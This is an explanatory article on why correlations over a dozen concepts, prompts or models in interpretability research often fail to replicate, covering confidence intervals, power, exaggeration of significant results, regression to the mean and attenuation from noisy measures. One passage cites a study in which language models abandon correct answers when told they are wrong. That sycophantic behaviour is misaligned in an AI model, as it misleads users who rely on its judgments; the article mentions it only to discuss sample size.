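# Small-sample correlations in interpretability research: why they fail to hold and how to replicate them

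## Correlations in interpretability research

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers want to know which internal quantities carry which information, and which parts of a network produce which behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

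Interpretability researchers often use correlations over small sets as evidence. They score, for example, a dozen concepts, prompts or models on two measures, find that the scores rise and fall together, and draw a general conclusion. The correlation can shrink or vanish when someone else doubles the set. Most of the reasons are familiar from older sciences, but language models add a few complications.

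### What researchers measure inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists one layer at a time, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so researchers treat a token's activations at one layer as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and talk about directions in that space.

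A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. Given one layer's activations for several hundred positive and negative reviews, it finds a rule that separates the two groups, and its accuracy on new reviews measures how easily the property can be read at that layer. High accuracy does not show that the network uses the property, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to suggest hypotheses about causes.

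A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs to change its output. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses a common method, which takes the difference between the average activations for answers that show a behaviour and for answers that do not. A sparse autoencoder feature is one of many directions that an auxiliary network learns in order to break activations into parts, with only a few directions active at a time. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a given behaviour.

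An *item* is one data point in a correlation, and it can be a concept, a prompt, a feature or a model.

### Correlation, sample and p-value

The usual measure of how closely two scores go together is Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*. If item *i* has the score *xᵢ* on one measure and *yᵢ* on the other, and the barred letters are averages over all items, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

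An item above average on both measures, or below average on both, adds to the numerator, while an item above on one and below on the other subtracts from it. The denominator keeps *r* between −1 and 1, where 1 means that all the items lie on a rising straight line and 0 means that there is no linear trend. The square of *r* is the share of the variance in one measure that a linear fit on the other accounts for. Many interpretability papers report Spearman's ρ, which applies the same calculation to ranks instead of raw scores and is therefore less sensitive to one extreme item.

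Researchers who study twelve concepts almost always want to draw a conclusion about a population, the larger set of concepts that the sample represents. This population is often harder to name in interpretability than in an opinion poll. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would count as a representative sample of language models and finds no clear principles for answering. One could ask the same about concepts.

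Researchers usually report *r* with a p-value and a confidence interval. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the population correlation were exactly zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the true correlation is zero, and it does not measure how strong the relationship is. A confidence interval is more useful for judging strength. It is a range of values for the population correlation, and the procedure that produces a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of samples if its assumptions hold.

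Both numbers assume that the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data had looked like. This holds for a confirmatory test, where the researcher fixes the hypothesis, items and analysis beforehand. It fails for an exploratory result, where the researcher chose the analysis at least partly after seeing the data. Such a result can be true, but its p-value is poor evidence that it is. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a study of how language models compress their memory that does not examine their internals, contains an unusually frank example of both kinds of analysis. The first ten claims in the experiment showed no effect. The researchers then wrote fifty more, which produced the published result, and they admit that this is exactly the condition under which people tune their materials. So they wrote another sixty and, before running anything on them, put them in a public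 repository with a predicted effect size and a rule for calling the result a failure. The effect held up, and its size fell within the predicted range.

Readers of interpretability papers often cannot tell whether a result was predicted in advance or found after looking at the data. Circuit research proceeds by repeated guesses and custom-made experiments, and Sharkey and colleagues note that published papers rarely show this process, only the final description. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) is an exception. It lists every registered directional prediction alongside its outcome and gives a lower status to choices its researchers made after seeing measured values.

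### Correlation across items, intervention within one

When researchers test whether concepts with higher probe accuracy are easier to steer, each concept gives them only one data point, made up of its probe accuracy and its steering effect. Testing whether adding a particular vector makes a particular model more truthful requires only one concept, and researchers can repeat the intervention on thousands of prompts.

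*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of published findings about AI models, calls evidence interventional when a deliberate change to something in the model led to a significantly different output. It calls evidence correlational when researchers measured a quantity and compared it across models, layers, sizes or conditions without changing anything inside the model. Steering experiments can involve both kinds. Every steering effect comes from an intervention, so for each concept there is causal evidence that the vector changes the output. But nobody intervened on how well the probe reads the concept. The link between probe accuracy and steerability is correlational because it rests on comparing concepts that also differ in how common they are in ordinary text, how many words express them and how the prompts were phrased.

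Most of the findings that *Modelpedia* draws from ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, rest on correlational evidence. The proportion is rough because a language model extracted the findings from only about 15% of the papers, and "correlational" here covers much more than correlation coefficients. Still, it fits the general impression that comparisons are more common than interventions.

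*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a correlation across 24 concept families, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. For each family, Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the activations of an intermediate layer, and measured how often this already gave the right next word. (The logit lens requires no training, so it is not a probe in the strict sense.) The best score over all layers predicted the largest steering effect with ρ between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from families where the logit-lens score is near zero and steering does nothing, which cluster in the bottom corner of the plot. Without them, ρ fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or above in the other three. A less uniform set of families, with varying prompt formats and numbers of possible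 answers, gave a ρ of only 0.18 (p = 0.54). Billa attributes the gap to these differences in format. That may well be right, but it also means that the strong correlation is specific to carefully matched families.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. For each concept, the researchers built a continuous range of directions, from one adjusted to separate the two classes of text as cleanly as possible to the plain difference between the class averages. They tested every direction along the range both as a probe and as a steering vector, holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best one for changing it. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, 59 of 60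 cases agreed with their prediction that steering would favour directions nearer to the difference of averages.

That is solid evidence about truthfulness and sentiment, but more texts would not make it evidence about a third concept. It also doesn't contradict a correlation across concepts. Concepts that are easy to read could still tend to be easy to steer, even if the best direction for reading any one of them is poor for steering it. A concept can also be easy to read but hard to steer at some layers of a single model. Billa found that a trained probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of a 26-layer model, while steering at the early layers had no effect.

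The sample size of a correlation across items is the number of items, however much data went into each. Braun built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in one model and tested each vector on 500 prompts. A behaviour was easier to steer when its training examples pointed in similar directions, and that correlation has 36 data points, not 18,000. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, makes the same point explicitly. One of its comparisons covers about 330 questions and 28 models, or about 9,240 answers, but the correlation across models has an n of 28. More questions would make each model's score more precise but would not increase n.

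### Why there are so few items

Studies don't simply use three hundred concepts partly because each one takes work to prepare. A probe needs labelled examples, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that assembling a dataset for even one concept may take substantial human effort, since the researcher must first define the concept precisely enough to label it. Each concept then needs its own steering vector. Braun used 250 pairs of examples per behaviour to make these vectors, although about 150 would have been enough for most behaviours.

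Circuits take more work to find. In the standard workflow described in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a researcher prepares one dataset to represent one task and runs a procedure that returns one circuit. When researchers search by hand, they choose a behaviour, decide what counts as a component, intervene on components to see which ones matter, guess at the role of each, and repeat until a stable subset remains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this process labour-intensive and dependent on subjective choices, and notes that it does not scale to the thousands of connections in even a moderately sized model. Researchers have also tended to pick tasks that are simple to define, which further limits the number of circuits available to study.

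Software is starting to make larger samples easier to build. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, comes with fifteen ready-made discovery tasks and lets users turn an existing dataset into a new one by filling in templates. Large sets of concepts are also possible. Billa cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues on 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Studies therefore stop at a dozen items more because of effort and habit than because they have to, at least when the items are concepts.

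Sample size is harder to increase when each data point is a model. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested which measure of shared representations between languages predicts how well a model carries a skill from English to other languages. They trained each of 21 models on five tasks with three to five settings per task, which took between 315 and 525 training runs. The best measure reached a ρ of 0.90 over 21 data points from five families of models, a sample they call small. Computing time is only one obstacle to adding models. Steering and most other work on activations require access to a model's internals, which companies often withhold, and the models that remain differ in size, training data and design all at once. Researchers also have not agreed on a standard set of models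 to study.

### A constructed example

A made-up case will help to keep the possible explanations apart. All of its numbers are constructed, and no experiment lies behind them.

A researcher works with a language model of 30 layers. She chooses twelve concepts, such as sentiment, politeness and past tense, and writes texts that express each one and texts that don't. For each concept, she trains a probe on the activations at one layer and records its accuracy on new texts. She also builds a steering vector and records how far it shifts the model's output. Across the twelve concepts, probe accuracy correlates with steering effect at *r* = 0.70, with a p-value of about 0.01. She concludes that concepts a probe reads more accurately are easier to steer. If this is true, researchers could check a probe before running a steering experiment.

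Then a colleague adds twelve more concepts, and the correlation over all twenty-four is 0.35, with a p-value of about 0.09. The share of variance in steering effect that probe accuracy accounts for drops more steeply than the correlation does, from 49% among the first twelve concepts to 12% among all twenty-four.

The correlation is still positive, and 0.35 falls within the 95% confidence interval around the original 0.70, which ran from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. But the new figure includes the original twelve concepts. The twelve new concepts alone would show almost no correlation if their scores had the same averages and spread as the original ones.

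Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The first correlation may have been high by chance, since a correlation computed from a dozen points can fall far from the population value. The researcher may have selected her concepts, for example by keeping those on which probing or steering had already looked promising. She may have tried several of the thirty layers, or several ways of scoring the steering effect, and reported the combination that gave the strongest correlation. The colleague's concepts may differ in kind from hers. Or some of the twenty-four concepts may be near-copies of one another (politeness and formality, say), in which case even the original twelve may have provided fewer than twelve independent pieces of evidence.

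## How uncertain a correlation from twelve items is

The 95% confidence interval around the constructed correlation of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. At the low end, probe accuracy accounts for about 4% of the variance in steering effect, which makes it useless for screening concepts. At the high end, it accounts for 83%, and a researcher could almost skip the steering experiment. A sample of twelve concepts is too small to distinguish these two cases, even with a p-value of 0.01.

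### Where the interval comes from

A correlation cannot exceed 1. When the population value is high, sample correlations bunch up below that ceiling and trail off on the other side, so an interval of the form "*r* plus or minus something" would have the wrong shape. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by stretching the scale near its ends:

$$z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

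On the new scale, sample values are roughly normally distributed, and their spread depends almost entirely on the number of items, *n*. The standard error, the typical distance between a sample value and the population value, is 1/√(*n* − 3).

For the constructed example, *r* = 0.70 becomes *z* = 0.867. With twelve concepts, the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.214 to 1.521. Converting both ends back with tanh, the inverse function, gives 0.21 and 0.91. As expected, the interval extends much further below 0.70 than above it.

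The same steps for all twenty-four constructed concepts (*r* = 0.35, standard error 1/√21) give an interval from −0.06 to 0.66. This is no narrower than the first interval, even though doubling the items shrank the margin on Fisher's scale from 0.65 to 0.43. The scale stretches correlations less near zero, so the same margin covers a wider range of correlations there. The twelve new concepts alone, with a correlation near zero, have an interval from −0.57 to 0.57. Halving the twelve-item margin on Fisher's scale takes 39 concepts, because the number of concepts minus 3 must quadruple, from 9 to 36.

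All of this assumes that the items are independent and that the two scores have a roughly bivariate normal distribution, meaning that their scatter plot is an elliptical cloud without long tails or separate clumps. Probe accuracies often violate the second assumption because many fall just below 100%.

### Power

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the population correlation has some stated value other than zero. It depends on the smallest correlation that counts as significant, which is 0.58 for twelve items and 0.40 for twenty-four (two-sided, at the 0.05 level). Fisher's approximation gives these figures:

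| True correlation | Power with 12 items | Power with 24 items | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6% | 7% | about 780 |
| 0.30 | 15% | 29% | about 85 |
| 0.50 | 37% | 71% | about 29 |
| 0.70 | 74% | 98% | about 14 |

Using twelve items makes sense only if the researcher already has reason to expect a correlation of about 0.7. If the true correlation is 0.30, she will miss it 85% of the time, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that there is no correlation.

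Low power also makes a significant result more likely to be a fluke. *Good and bad research practices*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, explains that the chance of a fluke when there is no effect stays at 5% whatever the sample size, while the chance of detecting a real effect falls as samples shrink. Suppose half the correlations researchers test are really 0.30 and the other half are zero. With twelve items, 15% of the real correlations and 5% of the zero ones come out significant, so a quarter of the significant results are flukes. With 85 items, about 6% of them are.

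### The significance filter

Even when the effect is real, a small study that reports it as significant will usually exaggerate it. With twelve items and a true correlation of 0.30, a positive result is significant only if it is 0.58 or higher, which is at least 1.9 times the true value. Significant results average about 0.67, or 2.2 times the true value. The constructed 0.70 is therefore close to what we would expect to read in a paper if the true correlation were 0.30 and only significant results were published. With twenty-four items, the average significant result would be about 0.51, still 1.7 times the true value.

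Correlations can be exaggerated even when each researcher runs one planned analysis on a fair sample, if researchers tend to write up significant results and drop the others. Choosing promising concepts or trying several layers can add to the exaggeration. Adding new items does not immediately remove it. In the constructed example, half the data behind the pooled correlation of 0.35 come from the twelve concepts whose result was selected this way.

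Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of how misleading significant results can be. A researcher assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the study many times with the same design, and looks only at the significant results. The Type S error rate is the share of these with the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average size of their estimated effects divided by the size of the true effect. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never occur. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%. With twelve items, the sign of a significant correlation is fairly reliable if the true correlation is 0.30, since only about one significant result in eighty would be negative. If the true correlation is 0.10, about one in five would be.

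Whether a sample is small depends on the size of the effect. In one of Gelman and Carlin's examples, a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for other parents, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on sex ratios had found differences of around one percentage point or less in most circumstances. Gelman and Carlin calculated that if the true difference were one percentage point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

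The calculation is only as reliable as the assumed effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist must come from outside the data at hand. They could draw on a large literature on sex ratios, but interpretability has little comparable evidence. Even within Billa's study, the correlation between reading and steering ranged from 0.18 to about 0.9. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of plausible values when good estimates are missing, and here that range would have to be wide.

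Some methodologists dislike these quantities. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, considers the Type S error incoherent because it only rules out an effect of exactly zero, and he would rather teach people about exaggeration in other ways. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026), he and his colleagues recommend reporting the critical effect size (the smallest estimate that could have been significant) or an estimate corrected for selection. Gelman replied, on the same page as Lakens's post, that his own measures are meant to show what selecting on significance does, and that he still thinks researchers should use them regularly.

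The critical effect size is most of what a reader needs to judge a significant correlation across a dozen items. It is the smallest correlation that would be significant, here 0.58, and calculating it requires no assumption about the true correlation. A reader who finds a true correlation that large implausible can conclude that a significant estimate is too high. The exaggeration ratio estimates how much too high, but it requires assuming a value for the true correlation.

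### When correlations settle down

Recalculating a correlation as each item arrives also shows how unstable it is. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) did this in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, using two questionnaire scales from an online study and adding participants in the order they had taken part. The correlation was 0.69 (p < 0.001) after 20 people and 0.26 after 274. It stayed within 0.1 of that final value only after 161 people.

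They then simulated the process for seven true correlations, from 0.1 to 0.7. For each, they generated a normally distributed population of one million cases and drew 100,000 samples of 1,000. Within each sample they computed the correlation for the first 20 cases, then the first 21, and so on up to 1,000. They recorded the point after which it stayed within a "corridor of stability" around the true value. For a true correlation of 0.2 and a corridor of about ±0.1, 80% of the samples had settled by *n* = 238. For a true correlation of 0.7, the figure was 65. Because the average published effect in personality and social psychology was 0.21, they concluded from results like these that a typical study's sample should approach 250.

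Schönbrodt (account name nicebread) reports in *corEvol*, the repository of corrected code, that a misplaced parenthesis kept the original code from applying Fisher's transformation, so it measured the corridor in plain units of *r*. With the transformation applied, the required sample is about 260 whatever the true correlation. The original figures are still correct if the corridor is defined as ±0.1 in *r*, and the authors came to prefer that version, but the claim that strong correlations settle sooner depends on this choice of scale.

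The 250 rule assumes a tolerance of ±0.1, which is stricter than many questions require, and effects typical of personality research, so it is not a minimum for interpretability studies. With a tolerance of ±0.2 and a true correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls to 20. That is also the smallest sample the simulation considered, so its results don't directly cover twelve items. Schönbrodt and Perugini found that moderately skewed and heavy-tailed data increased the required sample by a median of only 1.7%, but they did not test extreme departures from normality. The simulation also drew every case independently from one unchanging population, and a list of concepts may not be sampled that way.

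### One extreme item

At *n* = 12, a single item can produce most of a correlation. Take another constructed case, in which eleven concepts show no correlation at all and a twelfth lies *k* standard deviations above their average on both measures. (The standard deviations are those of the eleven.) Putting this into the formula for *r* gives

$$r=\frac{k^2}{n+k^2}$$

where *n* counts all the items. For *k* = 4 and *n* = 12 the result is 16/28, or 0.57, with a p-value of 0.052. Twelve more uncorrelated concepts would bring it down only to 0.40. Without the extreme concept it is zero.

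Spearman's rank correlation limits the influence of the extreme concept, which ranks twelfth on both lists however far out it lies. If the other eleven ranks are uncorrelated, the result is 0.23. Ranking doesn't help when several items cluster in a corner of the plot, and two of Billa's rank correlations depended heavily on such a cluster. Ranking also doesn't make a sample more informative. The usual standard error for Spearman's coefficient is about 3% larger than Fisher's, so a rank correlation of 0.70 over twelve items has an interval of about 0.19 to 0.91.

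A permutation test uses shuffling instead of assuming a normal distribution. The researcher randomly reassigns the steering effects to the concepts thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as far from zero as the real one. The resulting p-value is valid even when the data aren't normally distributed, provided the items are independent. The test doesn't give an interval or raise the power, and it protects little against the extreme concept. One shuffle in twelve keeps that concept's two scores together, and about half of those shuffles produce a correlation as high as the original, so the p-value is again close to 0.05.

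The bootstrap draws new sets of twelve concepts from the original twelve, with replacement, and uses the spread of the resulting correlations as an interval. Any given concept is missing from about 35% of these sets. In the constructed case, the sets without the extreme concept make the bootstrap correlations spread widely, which is a useful warning. But the sets can contain only concepts that the researcher already has, and with so few concepts, simple bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

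The easiest check is to leave out each item in turn and recompute *r*. This reveals a single extreme item, but it can miss two extreme items that lie close together, because either one keeps the correlation strong when the other is removed.

### Six models and twenty-seven

Two recent AI papers discuss the statistical power of their own correlations. Neither studies model internals, but both treat each model as one item, as many interpretability studies do.

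Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six language models whether hotel reviews were genuine and then told the models they were wrong. To test whether a model that calls nearly every review genuine has less opportunity to give in, Jittham correlated the share of reviews each model first called genuine with how often it abandoned a correct answer. The correlation was *r* = −0.16 (p = 0.77). Jittham calls this "suggestive support" in the main text but inconclusive in an appendix, and inconclusive is the better description. The appendix gives an interval of about −0.85 to 0.70 (Fisher's formula gives a slightly higher upper end, 0.75). With six models, only a correlation stronger than 0.81 in either direction would have been significant.

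Jittham also notes that one model, GPT-4.1, drives the pattern. It called 92.5% of the reviews genuine before any pressure, far more than the others. The paper's scores give a correlation of *r* = +0.54 across the other five models, so removing GPT-4.1 reverses the sign even though the study contains 4,800 judgments. Jittham suggests at least 15 to 20 models for future work, but also calculates that 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.50 needs about 29. Power would be about 47% with 15 models and about 62% with 20.

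*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. It proposes a score for predicting how well an image classifier will perform on unfamiliar data. Across 27 classifiers, the score's correlation with actual accuracy ranged from 0.905 to 0.984 on five test sets. The paper reports permutation tests, Fisher and bootstrap confidence intervals, and a leave-one-out check in which no correlation changed by more than 0.026. It also simulates the power of the rank correlation test, which with 27 models is 0.682 for a true correlation of 0.5, 0.966 for 0.7 and 0.998 for 0.8.

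Mahbub and Biswas's table starts at a correlation of 0.5. By Fisher's approximation, 27 models would detect a true correlation of 0.30 only about a third of the time, so the same collection of classifiers would be poorly suited to finding a weak relationship. Mahbub and Biswas also say that their power rules out "under-powered false positives", but this is too strong. High power makes false positives a smaller share of all significant results, as in the textbook calculation, but a test of a correlation that is really zero still comes out significant 5% of the time at any sample size.

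### Power at the observed correlation

Mahbub and Biswas add that all five of their observed correlations correspond to power above 0.998. This calculation assumes that each observed correlation equals the true one. The power values in their table instead assume a true correlation of 0.5, so they depend on the study's design and not on its results.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that for any given test this "observed power" is just the p-value in another form. A p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to observed power of about 50%, and smaller p-values correspond to higher power. They mainly criticized calculating it after a non-significant result to decide whether the study was large enough. Since non-significant results nearly always have low observed power, the calculation can't distinguish a missed effect from an absent one. They recommend using the confidence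 interval to see which values the data don't exclude.

In the constructed example, with *r* = 0.70 and *n* = 12, observed power is 74%, but the confidence interval for the correlation is too wide for that figure to mean much. Power is about 10% if the true correlation is at the lower end of the interval, 0.21, and above 99% if it is at the upper end.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) partly defends these calculations. It accepts that observed power is uninformative for borderline results, but adds that anyone who plans a new study from an old estimate faces the same uncertainty. Very strong results avoid this problem because even the lower end of their interval implies high power. The correlations that Mahbub and Biswas found are this strong. The weakest, 0.905 over 27 models, has an interval of about 0.80 to 0.96, and their own table gives power of 0.998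 for a correlation of 0.80. Their statement is therefore sound, at least if the 27 classifiers count as independent. But the interval is enough to support it, so a reader who has the interval doesn't need the power figure.

Power is more useful after the fact when there are several studies. Replication Index points out that a long run of significant results is implausible if each study had only a modest chance of success. If the true correlation were 0.50, five independent studies with twelve items each would all reach significance less than 1% of the time. Five published successes with no failures would be a reason to suspect unpublished studies or flexible analysis.

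## Regression to the mean in noisy and selected items

Confidence intervals and power calculations assume that the items are a random sample, but researchers rarely choose concepts at random. They try a few dozen, notice where the probe or the steering vector seems to work, and study those more closely. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but some of the concepts will have been selected because they scored well by chance, and their scores will tend to fall when somebody measures them again.

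### Why extreme scores fall back

Francis Galton described the effect in 1886, using the heights of parents and their adult children. Very tall parents had tall children, but on average the children were less exceptional than the parents. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, points out that the pattern runs in both directions, so short fathers tend to have taller sons, and short sons tend to have taller fathers. A son's height cannot affect his father's, so the explanation has to be statistical rather than causal.

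The usual model splits each score in two:

$$x=t+e$$

Here *x* is the score that a researcher records, *t* is the item's true value (the average it would get over endless repetitions), and *e* is noise that averages zero and is independent of *t*. Reliability is the share of the variance in the recorded scores that comes from the true values and would therefore recur:

$$R=\frac{\operatorname{var}(t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

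Now suppose the researcher measures every item twice, with fresh noise each time. The two scores have only *t* in common, so their covariance is var(*t*). The slope of the line that best predicts the second score from the first is this covariance divided by the variance of the first score, which is *R*. With μ for the average of all items, the expected retest score is therefore

$$E[x_2\mid x_1]=\mu+R\,(x_1-\mu)$$

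If true values and noise are normally distributed, an item keeps, on average, exactly the fraction *R* of its distance from the mean.

Even accurate measurements show regression to the mean. Shanks simulated the heights of English men, with an average of 175 cm, a standard deviation of 10 cm and a measurement error of 3 cm. The quarter who measured tallest averaged 188.3 cm, but their true average was 187.2 cm. The formula gives the same result, since reliability is 100/109, or 0.92, and 92% of their measured 13.3 cm lead over the overall average is 12.2 cm.

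Interpretability measures can be much noisier than that. Suppose the researcher in the constructed example had started with 48 candidate concepts and her measure of probe accuracy had a reliability of 0.5. The 12 concepts with the highest scores would average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If she measured them again on new texts, they would average about 0.64, because half of their original lead was due to chance.

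Neither the model nor the concepts changed between the two measurements, and nobody did anything improper. But a researcher who expects the scores to stay the same can easily attribute the shift to a cause that doesn't exist. If she rewrote the texts for the 12 lowest-scoring concepts and tested them again, their average would rise from −1.27 to −0.64 even if the new texts were no better than the old ones. To tell whether the rewriting helped, she would have to re-measure some low-scoring concepts with their original texts.

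A language model computes practically the same activations each time it reads the same text, so the noise between repeated measurements comes from choices the researcher could equally well have made another way, such as which texts illustrate a concept or which random seed starts the probe's training. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) counts a choice as noise if the reported result doesn't specify it and the alternatives are interchangeable, as with the wording of an instruction. A choice that the result does specify, such as the number of shots in "two-shot accuracy", is part of the question. Rerunning a probe on identical texts will give a reliability near 1, but this reveals almost nothing about how the concept would score on other texts.

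Scores also regress between two different measures. If probe accuracy and steering effect correlate at *r*, a concept that lies *k* standard deviations above average on the first will lie, on average, *rk* above average on the second. With *r* = 0.30, the 12 concepts that a probe reads best would average only 0.38 standard deviations above the mean in steerability. This would hold even with perfect measurements, because other things also affect how easy a concept is to steer. The essay *Why the tails come apart* gives a sporting version, in which the players with the fastest serves on record are very good but not the best of their time. (The essay gives the multiplier as R-squared, but it is *r* itself.)

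### How noisy interpretability measures are

Researchers often use language models to explain sparse autoencoder features. One model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description, and another model scores the description. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when some arbitrary part of this procedure changes. They compared four scoring methods on roughly 250 features at a time, in a small model (Pythia-160M) and a larger one (Apertus-8B):

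- Simulation: the scoring model predicts from the description how active the feature is on each token.
- Detection: the scoring model picks out the texts that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones the description fits.
- Purity: the score measures whether strong activations occur only on the described concept.

Each cell of the table gives the reliability for Pythia and then for Apertus.

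| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

An estimate of reliability can be negative even though reliability cannot, so the values in the first row for simulation and purity are best read as zero. On these measures, a feature's score on one draw of texts carries almost no information about its score on the next. Detection is slightly more reliable on Pythia, at 0.18, but if a researcher kept the top quarter of features by detection score, those features' average lead over the full set would shrink from 1.27 standard deviations to about 0.23 on a new draw.

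Average scores can make a measure look stable even when the ranking of individual features is not. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, yet under new draws the ten or twenty best features by simulation, detection or purity overlapped about as much as random picks would. van der Ben and colleagues also found low reliability when they switched to a different collection of text, but they interpret this result more cautiously because a feature that responds to encyclopedia prose may really be less active on computer code. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which they treat as general web text. The top ten features by simulation score on these two collections overlapped less than chance would predict.

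Circuits raise a related problem. Researchers often find them by scoring each connection in the network by how much the output changes when its signal is replaced with the signal from an altered prompt, then keeping the connections with the highest average scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated these scores exactly for GPT-2 small on two tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With a popular fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

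Those figures overstate the problem, because researchers average over prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. The stability of the finished circuit is a better indication. Méloux and colleagues redrew each dataset 100 times, sampling prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole search with the fast methods. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799.

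The cutoff explains part of this, because a small change in score can move a connection near it into or out of the circuit. Connections that barely made the cutoff are also the most likely to have been included because of a lucky set of prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which means that two circuits of equal size would have to share about 89% of their connections.

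A measure can also look unreliable because it compares things that don't correspond. Li and Ni trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, with several random seeds and tested whether each dimension of its internal representation had similar values for the same images across runs. The reliability was 0.003. Two training runs can store the same information along different axes, so a given dimension in one run has no particular counterpart in the next. Li and Ni then used half the images to find a rotation that aligned the representations. When they tested the rotation on the other half, the reliability was 0.813.

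None of these numbers applies directly to probe accuracy or steering effects. A researcher has to measure each of her concepts at least twice to estimate how reliable those measurements are.

### What noise does to a correlation

Independent noise in two measures adds to the variance of each but not to their covariance. In the formula for *r*, the denominator grows while the numerator stays the same, so the correlation shrinks:

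$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true values}}\times\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Measurement noise weakens observed correlations, an effect called attenuation. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.60 between the true values appears as 0.30 in the recorded scores, even in a very large sample. The recorded correlation can exceed 0.5 only by chance or through shared noise.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed inverting the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This is risky with a dozen items. If both measures in the constructed example had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected version of *r* = 0.70 would be 1.40, which is impossible.

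Li and Ni had the same problem with far more data. They studied two scores for how difficult a training image is for a classifier, one for how wrong the network's prediction is early in training and one for how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. Both scores describe the course of training rather than the network's internal workings, but they are still noisy numbers computed from a network. Li and Ni corrected the correlation between the two scores within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. In 70 classes the result was larger than 1 in absolute value, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by numbers that small can produce extremely large values. Li and Ni also prove that, under mild conditions, the correction's mean squared error is infinite in any finite sample, even if the researcher estimates the correlation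 and the reliabilities from separate training runs.

Their alternative corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, which keeps the correction small. It works when there are many items. In simulations with a reliability of 0.2, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048 with 500 items, but with 20 items it made no correction 94% of the time. For a correlation over twelve concepts, then, the attenuation formula is more useful as a warning about what the measures could show than as a way to recover the true value.

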